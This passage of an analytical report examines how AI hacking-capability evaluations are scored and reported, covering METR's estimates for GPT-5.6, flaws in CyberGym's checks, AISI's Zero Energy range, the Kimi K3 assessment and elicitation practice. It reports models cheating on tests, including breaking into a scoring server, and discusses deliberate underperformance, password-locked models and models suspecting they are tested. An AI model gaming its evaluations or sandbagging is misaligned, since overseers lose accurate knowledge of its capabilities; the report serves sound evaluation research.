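|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The two higher estimates therefore extrapolate far beyond the longest task. Discarding runs made this worse because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

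METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That is a sensible fallback, but it means the test contributed little to the judgement.

Some cheating in hacking tests demonstrates real skill. An agent that breaks into the scoring server has carried out an attack, and one that finds a published exploit has done what many attackers would do. Testers can record these as separate findings, but neither is evidence that the agent could have exploited the flaw in the task.

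### When CyberGym credits the wrong flaw

An agent can also follow every rule and still get credit for triggering the wrong flaw. CyberGym's automatic check tests only whether an input crashes the vulnerable and repaired versions of a program, so it doesn't identify which flaw caused the crash. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) audited all 1,507 tasks in November 2026. They treated the flaw behind each task's stored crash report as the intended one, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two program versions matched it. They found at least one mismatch in 338 tasks (22.4%).

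| Problem | Tasks | Consequence in CyberGym's default setting |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | A good input may crash both versions and earn nothing |
| The description and patch both concern a different flaw from the crash report | 110 | An agent that follows the description may look for the wrong flaw |
| The description is misleading but the patch is right | 14 | The agent may lose time, but the check still works |
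| The patch is unrelated but the description is right | 9 | None, because neither the agent nor the check uses the patch |

Many of these errors come from the original project records. Some commit messages named the wrong function or repeated text from another change, and CyberGym's descriptions contain the same mistakes. In other cases, the developers had fixed one copy of some faulty code but not another.

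The check can also go wrong when all the materials agree. One task concerned a flaw in how HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text, reads a certain kind of table in a font file. The agent's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the library. The repaired version also happened to fix the flaw behind that crash, so the check recorded a success.

In one full run, the model GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%). Ding and Wu judged that 89 of these passes triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and they lacked the evidence to decide on 10 more. Excluding both groups lowered the score to 78.8%. In tasks whose description and patch both concerned a different flaw from the crash report, 40% of the passes triggered the wrong flaw, compared with 3.7% in tasks with no detected problem.

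The check also wrongly rejected 20 inputs that triggered the intended flaw, because they crashed both versions. Crediting them would put the score at 80.1%.

The 85.3% score overstates how often the agent reproduces a reported flaw by about 5 to 7 points. But it is too low for an attacker who only wants to crash the program, through any flaw, because GLM-5.3's final input crashed the vulnerable version in 1,435 tasks (95.2%).

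The corrected score is provisional. An automatic comparison of crash reports decided 782 of the cases, and a language model judged nearly all the others. Nobody has independently checked these verdicts, which cover only one run of one model.

### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy result, published on 1 December 2026, is harder to judge because the successes appear genuine but the conditions were unusual. AISI built the range over five months with the security company SpecterOps. The agents started on an attacking machine without login details and had to recover an administrator's credential from the research part of the network. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI told the agents the objective but gave no hints. AISI also monitored their actions to keep them within the limits of the test.

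Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the two Astra models solved the range in every completed run, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would. Despite a long list of caveats, AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

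The caveats, most of which Help Net Security lists, point in different directions:

| Condition of the test | Result compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| A router error let the agents reach internal systems from the start | Too high for an attacker who starts outside |
| The models' safeguards were off | Too high for an attacker who uses the public version |
| No security team responded | Too high for a network with an active team |
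| One set of Windows protections was off, and the updates dated from before September 2026 | Too high for a network that has both |
| The agents needed only one credential | Too high for an attack that has to achieve more |
| The agents had no internet access | Too low |
| No person helped, and AISI thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could raise the results | Too low |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Could be either |

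The router error matters most because it accidentally provided the first part of a route. Real companies make similar mistakes, and exploiting one takes skill.

A high score can also overstate capability because the test had no defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which gives a security team plenty of time to react. Breached.Company describes an exercise in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked an organisation whose team isolated the affected computers within 2 to 20 minutes. The attackers had to give up that route and start again with access granted to them, but they still took over the organisation's domain, so a fast response doesn't guarantee safety. Those attackers were people, and nobody has shown how the Astra models would cope with such a team.

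The safeguards don't change what the models can do, but they blocked most jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests, so they matter to anyone who uses the public version. They wouldn't stop someone who stole the weights or used an equally capable open model.

The network's simplicity is the hardest caveat to weigh, because a larger company has more to search and more systems that the agent may not understand, but also more old and neglected machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

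AISI calls the result a floor because the models behaved in ways it hadn't seen before, such as designing experiments and building their own tools. This is weak support, because it shows how the models solved the range but little about what else they could solve. A better reason is that both models succeeded in every completed run, so the range never reached the limit of their ability.

The claim therefore holds only for the conditions AISI tested. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence from that starting position, on that network and with nobody responding. No run tested whether it could break into a company from outside or stay ahead of a security team.

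A perfect record on one range is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on other targets. On Irregular's challenges, which use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" tier and on none of the tier above.

### When a score is a lower bound

A score is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with a model if the agent actually did what it was credited with and the attacker could match the test conditions, including the information, starting position, model version, budget and number of attempts. Better elicitation could then only raise the score. If either requirement isn't met, the score may be too high, however carefully the testers elicited the model.

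The same score can therefore be a lower bound for one attacker and not for another. On Zero Energy, it depends on the attacker's access and on the target:

| Attacker | Is the Zero Energy result a lower bound? |
|---|---|
| Has a version without safeguards and similar access to a similar network that nobody is watching | Yes, allowing for the small number of runs |
| Has the same version but starts outside the network | No, because the router error removed that stage |
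| Uses the public version | No, because the safeguards may block the attack |
| Faces an active security team | No, because the test had none |

METR's estimate of 11.3 hours is closer to a lower bound than its other two, because for this one METR gave no credit for runs in which it detected cheating. The estimate could still be too high if METR missed some successful cheating, or if the true value is in the lower part of the interval, which starts at 5 hours.

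A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. To claim a minimum success rate, evaluators need the lower end of the confidence interval, which is about 2% for one success in ten attempts.

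## How to report how hard a test tried to draw out capability

Readers can't judge whether a score is too low, too high or about right without details that only the testers know. If the testers publish a percentage without the budget or the number of attempts or refusals, nobody else can estimate how likely a capable model was to fail. The list below applies to tests of any dangerous capability, although its examples are hacking tests.

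### What testers should state

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The attacker the test represents, including what they know and can afford | A budget or hint is realistic only for a particular attacker |
| The exact model version, its settings and who ran it | Two providers can run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision |
| The information given at each hint level | A hint can remove the skill that the test is supposed to measure |
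| The scaffold, tools and internet access | A missing tool can look like a missing skill |
| Whether safeguards were active | With safeguards on, the score also depends on how often the model refuses |
| Every limit, and how many failed attempts reached it | An agent that ran out of budget might have succeeded later |
| The number of attempts per task | More attempts raise any-of-k rates and make zeros more informative |
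| The scoring rule, including submissions and feedback | The same transcript can pass under one rule and fail under another |
| The number of refusals and cheating attempts, and how testers scored them | Discarding them and counting them as failures can give very different scores |
| The staff time spent improving the agent | Little effort leaves more room for an attacker to do better |

Refusals can greatly change a result. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 attempts and scored 9.4%, which implies that it succeeded in all of the other 11. Its success rate is therefore 9.4% if refusals count as failures and 100% if testers discard them. Neither number is a good estimate of its skill, since the 11 attempts may have been on easier tasks. But Kassianik and colleagues printed the refusals next to the score, so readers can see the problem.

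Total staff time is more useful with a record of what the staff tried. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to log every change they make, including those they later drop, with the reason for it and its effect. (This is the network of government institutes that tested models E and F.) If the log shows that the first week of work raised the score from 20% to 32% and the third week raised it from 34% to 35%, another week of the same work would probably add little. If the last change had instead added ten percentage points, the testers would have stopped too early.

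Improving the agent on the same tasks that produce the final score makes the score too high. For example, suppose testers try 20 prompts on 40 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. The best of the 20 will score about 44% on average, just by luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests trying ideas on two to five tasks and then splitting the rest, with a rule of thumb of 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. Most hacking benchmarks are too small for this. With 71 tasks, the final score would come from only about 14 to 21 of them. In its example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) instead suggests tuning on a public set of tasks and taking the score from a private one.

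### How to present the results

**Success curves.** A chart of success against tokens or cost is more useful than a single number. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high end shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve, while the low end shows how accessible the capability is to everyone else. The chart should mark where the limit was and note any limits that the horizontal axis doesn't show. In their main experiment, for instance, each model call could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, however large the total budget was.

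A **hint ladder** reports results at every level of information, using the same tasks, limits and number of attempts. Giving hints only on the tasks that the agent failed saves money but can reverse the result. If an agent solves 8 of 20 tasks without hints, then 3 of the other 12 with hints, the published rates would be 40% without hints and 25% with them, which makes the hints look harmful. If the agent would still have solved the first 8 with hints, its rate with hints is 55%. Some of the 3 extra successes may also have come from having a second attempt, which testers can check only by repeating the 12 tasks without hints.

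An invented ladder for 20 tasks with five attempts each might look like this:

| Information given | Single-attempt rate | Any-of-five rate | Failed attempts that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 30% | 70% |
| Location of the flaw | 31% | 50% | 35% |
| Location and type | 33% | 50% | 30% |
| Complete list of steps | 68% | 80% | 10% |

Testers should report both success rates, because readers may have different attackers in mind. The last column shows that the 12% may be low partly because the agent ran out of budget while searching.

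It helps to report where in a test a model failed. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test attacks on industrial control systems. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before those systems, so the failure provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version later completed the range.

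**Intervals.** Ten attempts at one task provide less information about other tasks than one attempt at each of ten tasks. If testers make m attempts at each task, they can correct for this by multiplying the variance of the success rate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike the attempts at one task are. It is 0 if every task is equally difficult and 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. With 40 tasks, ten attempts at each and a 30% success rate, the 95% interval is the following:

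| ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% ± 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 30% ± 10.5 points |
| 1 | 30% ± 14.2 points |

If ρ is 0.5, raising the number of attempts per task from 10 to 100 narrows the interval only from 10.5 points to 10.1, so the money is better spent on more tasks. A 2026 report from CAISI recommends a statistical model that separates variation between tasks from variation between attempts and estimates each task's difficulty. CAISI demonstrated it on 22 AI models, but on question-answering benchmarks, not agents.

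Some charts show the best and worst attempts instead of a confidence interval. AISI does this for The Last Ones, with ten attempts per model. The range between best and worst is informative, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the average. It grows as testers add attempts, while a confidence interval shrinks.

### Evidence that the testers tried hard enough

METR's protocol has the most practical definition of sufficient elicitation. It asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. This leaves out improvements that would take a research breakthrough, so meeting it says more about what attackers could do in the next few weeks than in the next few years. Several kinds of evidence can help to show that a test meets this standard:

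| Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The success curve is flat at the limit | A scaffold or stopping rule that keeps the agent from using more budget |
| Further tuning adds little | Methods the testers never tried |
| Further hints add little | A missing tool or broken task that blocks the agent at every level |
| Transcripts show few avoidable failures | Deliberate underperformance, and mistakes the reviewers don't recognise |
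| The score matches the best known result | A weakness that both tests share |
| An independent team can't improve the score | Methods that need more time or access than the team had |

A small gain from better prompts is weak evidence about what further training would do. *The Elicitation Game* tested password-locked models, including some made especially resistant to elicitation. Prompting recovered the hidden ability even in the resistant models on multiple-choice questions, but only further training did so when the task was writing code. Hacking is more like writing code than answering multiple-choice questions, so testers who tried only prompts should say so, particularly if attackers will be able to retrain the model.

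Transcript review gives stronger evidence if the testers choose the transcripts at random. If they read 59 randomly chosen failures and find no sign of a refusal or a broken tool, they can conclude with 95% confidence that such signs occur in fewer than 5% of the failures. They cannot conclude this from reading a few failures that they picked as interesting. Successful models need checking too. In AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts, one of the newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. It might have scored higher without the warnings.

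Testers can automate part of the review with keyword searches or another language model, as long as they check a sample of the labels by hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to report when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, and warns that a model may suspect this without writing it.

**Comparison with other results** requires the fewest resources of any check. Before a full run, testers can try a few tasks and compare their score with the developer's published one. A much lower score suggests a faulty setup, such as a provider running the model at reduced precision. A matching score is only weak evidence of good elicitation, since the developer may have used the same simple scaffold. For a new model on a private benchmark, there is no other score to compare with.

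**An independent attempt** is the most direct way to apply METR's definition. The testers could give an outside team the tuning tasks and two weeks, then run the team's agent on the private tasks. If the score rises from 30% to 33%, the first team probably didn't miss much that was easy to find. If it rises to 50%, the original conclusion needs revising. The outside team should have the same access as the attacker the test is concerned with. If the team can reach the model only through a commercial interface, its failure to raise the score is weak evidence of what an attacker with the weights could do.

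### Extrapolating from cheap runs

Testers can often learn what a larger budget would do without paying for it on every attempt. Suppose they make 400 attempts with a limit of 5 million tokens. The agent succeeds in 100 (25%), gives up in 60 (15%) and is still working in the other 240 (60%). The testers have saved the state of those 240, so they choose 40 at random and let them continue to 50 million tokens, and 10 of the 40 succeed. The estimated success rate at 50 million tokens is

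25% + 60% × (10/40) = 40%

The 95% interval is about 34% to 49%, counting only the uncertainty from the 40 continued attempts. Continuing 40 attempts uses about a sixth of the budget needed to continue all 240. Testers have to choose the 40 at random, because continuing only the promising attempts will make the estimate too high.

The testers have no data beyond 50 million tokens, so they have to assume a shape for the curve. If the success rate kept rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, it would gain another 15 percentage points with the next tenfold increase and reach 55% at 500 million tokens. If it levelled off just after 50 million, it would stay at 40%. Both are possible, so a report should present 55% as a scenario and state the assumption next to it.

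Three of the earlier results suggest keeping such extrapolations short. Doubling the limit barely helped Model E, even though most of its failed attempts had reached the original limit, so a larger budget won't necessarily raise the success rate even when many attempts are unfinished. Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets than older ones, so testers can't safely use the slope from last year's model to predict a new model's gains. Some tasks show no successes until the budget is large. With a limit of 5 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have had no successes on Zero Energy at any budget tested, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. Milestone scores are more useful than completions in that case, because they can rise long before the first success.

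### What existing guidance asks for

Most of the guidance on elicitation is voluntary. UK AISI has standardised how its own teams run elicitation experiments and published its checklist. In the US, the government document NIST AI 800-2 covers benchmark evaluations. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as a draft for voluntary adoption. CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026, and the International Network's July document still links to the draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large AI developers, also publishes guidance on evaluations but has no legal power over its members.

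The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closest to law. Developers choose whether to sign it, but they can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a hacking test, this means that the score reflects the agent's skill and not a fault in the test, that it is informative about real targets, and that another team could get the same result.

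| Guidance | Status | What it asks of testers |
|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at AISI | Research recommendation | Report success as a function of budget, state the protocol and compare models over the same wide range of budgets |
| METR | Voluntary example, version 0.1 | Tune on separate tasks, allow a large budget, read the transcripts of incomplete runs and ask whether another team could easily do better |
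| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Voluntary | Record every change, the provider, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the scoring method, and give intervals |
| EU code, Appendix 3 | Voluntary to sign, tied to binding law | Show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

The International Network's document is the most detailed official one, but it has a large gap for hacking tests because it puts agents outside its scope. The Network says that many of its practices apply to agents, but for advice on scaffolds and isolated test environments it refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft and METR's 2024 protocol.

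METR's protocol is also unusual in giving a number for the budget. It sets the minimum computing budget for a task at twice the cost of paying a person to do it. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, so at an assumed $100 an hour, the minimum would be $4,000 per attempt. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, $4,000 would buy about 4.7 billion tokens, 47 times AISI's limit. An agent that is stuck would waste most of them, so METR's minimum may be needlessly high for weak agents.

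The guidance also differs on whether every model should get the same prompts. McFadyen and colleagues want matched conditions, so that differences in score come from the models. The International Network agrees that the scoring must be the same for every model, but it allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Testers who need to rank models and also judge danger can report one score with matched prompts and another with the best prompts they found for each model.

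Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate. They argue that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. A developer who followed their proposal might therefore have to admit that a low score doesn't show the model is safe, which is more useful to a regulator than a confident claim with no stated basis.

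### The assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. They used two tests, and disclosed much more about one than about the other:

| Item | ExploitBench (41 browser flaws) | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A known flaw | Access to the network |
| Scaffold and tools | Not stated | Not stated |
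| Safeguards | Off for US models; Kimi K3's own did not prevent attempts | The same |
| Token limit | Not stated | 100 million |
| Attempts that reached the limit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | 10 |
| Scoring | Milestones, up to running the attacker's own code | Steps and full completions |
| Cheating | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effort spent improving the agent | Not stated | Not stated |

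The omissions probably don't change the assessment's main conclusion that Kimi K3 is well below the best US models. On ExploitBench, the best US models got their own code to run on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. When Lee and Brumley moved GPT-5.5 to its developer's scaffold, it got its own code to run on only one more flaw, so a poor choice of scaffold is unlikely to explain a gap of 20. The Last Ones is weaker evidence, because two equally good models making ten attempts each would still show a gap as large as one completion against six about 6% of the time. But Kimi K3 also completed far fewer steps on average.

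An independent team at Irregular reached a similar ranking. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Irregular's tests on a copy of the model that it hosted itself. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks, but it solved none in FrontierCyber, which involves finding flaws in real systems. Irregular judged that the strongest closed models still had a clear advantage. The report doesn't state the budget or number of attempts either, but the two teams would have had to make similar mistakes on different tests to be wrong in the same direction.

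The claim that Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2 depends more on the missing details. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, a gap that different token limits or numbers of attempts could produce. The claim is probably still right, because Kimi K3 also got further on The Last Ones and Irregular found it more reliable over long sessions.

The omissions matter most for anyone who reads the zero on ExploitBench as a sign that Kimi K3 can't build a complete browser exploit. If the testers made one attempt per flaw, and the flaws were independent and equally difficult, 41 failures would rule out only success rates above about 7%. At a rate just below that, an attacker who can retry would still have a good chance of succeeding. The testers also report no further training of the model, which attackers can do once they have the weights. UK AISI and CAISI don't claim that the capability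 is absent, and they call the results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro shows that fuller reporting is practical. AISI gave the limits and number of attempts for both its CTF tasks and The Last Ones, and plotted progress against tokens. It also said that it had repeated the few tasks DeepSeek refused, and that it had probably slightly underestimated both models because it hadn't tried to optimise the setup for them.

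### Two developers' reports

OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra found that the model met the Critical threshold and disclosed that ExploitBench may overlap with the training data. Readers need fewer details about elicitation when a report finds that a model has a capability. A genuine attack on a hardened browser shows that the capability exists whether it took one attempt or a hundred, although the number of attempts would help defenders estimate an attacker's costs.

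When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it claimed to have reduced the model's hacking ability by removing material about hacking from the training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, and a similar version without this filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Comparing two versions of the same model is a good design, and the filtered version failed twice as often (19.0% against 9.5%). Moonshot also disclosed that the filtered version still outperformed the previous model. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

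The news article gives no token limit, number of attempts or number of tasks. If the limit was low, the filtering may have made the model slower at hacking without making it less capable, and a larger budget could close the gap. The most important missing result is the model's score after further training, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and an attacker could then train the model on the sort of material that Moonshot removed. If a few days of such training brought the score back to 90%, the filtering would do little to stop a skilled attacker, though it might still hinder people who can't train models.

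### The costs of fuller reporting

Most items on the list take little effort to report, because the testers chose the conditions themselves and the software logs the rest. The work behind them is expensive, especially long attempts, repeated tuning and the use of an independent team. METR designed its full protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The International Network considers it an open question what evaluators with less money should do first. A reasonable order is to read a random sample of failures, then continue a random sample of unfinished attempts, and pay for an outside team only if the score is close to a threshold. More elicitation won't change the decision if the model has already passed the threshold.

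Results from a better protocol can't be compared directly with older results. AISI therefore keeps a fixed set of 70 tasks at 2.5 million tokens to track the trend over time, and also runs its full set of 96 tasks at 50 million tokens to better estimate what a model can do. Developers who can run only one of these tests should choose the larger one for decisions about safeguards. They can still calculate the success rate at 2.5 million tokens from the same attempts, provided that the prompts and scaffold haven't changed.

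A prompt or scaffold that doubles an agent's success rate would do the same for a criminal using that agent. Testers can publish how many changes they tried, what kind they were and how much each kind helped, without publishing the prompts or code. They should also keep the test tasks private, since publishing them would let future models learn the answers. Outsiders can't reproduce the result without these materials. Testers can partly make up for this by giving the full transcripts to a few trusted reviewers, who then state publicly which of the reported items they checked.
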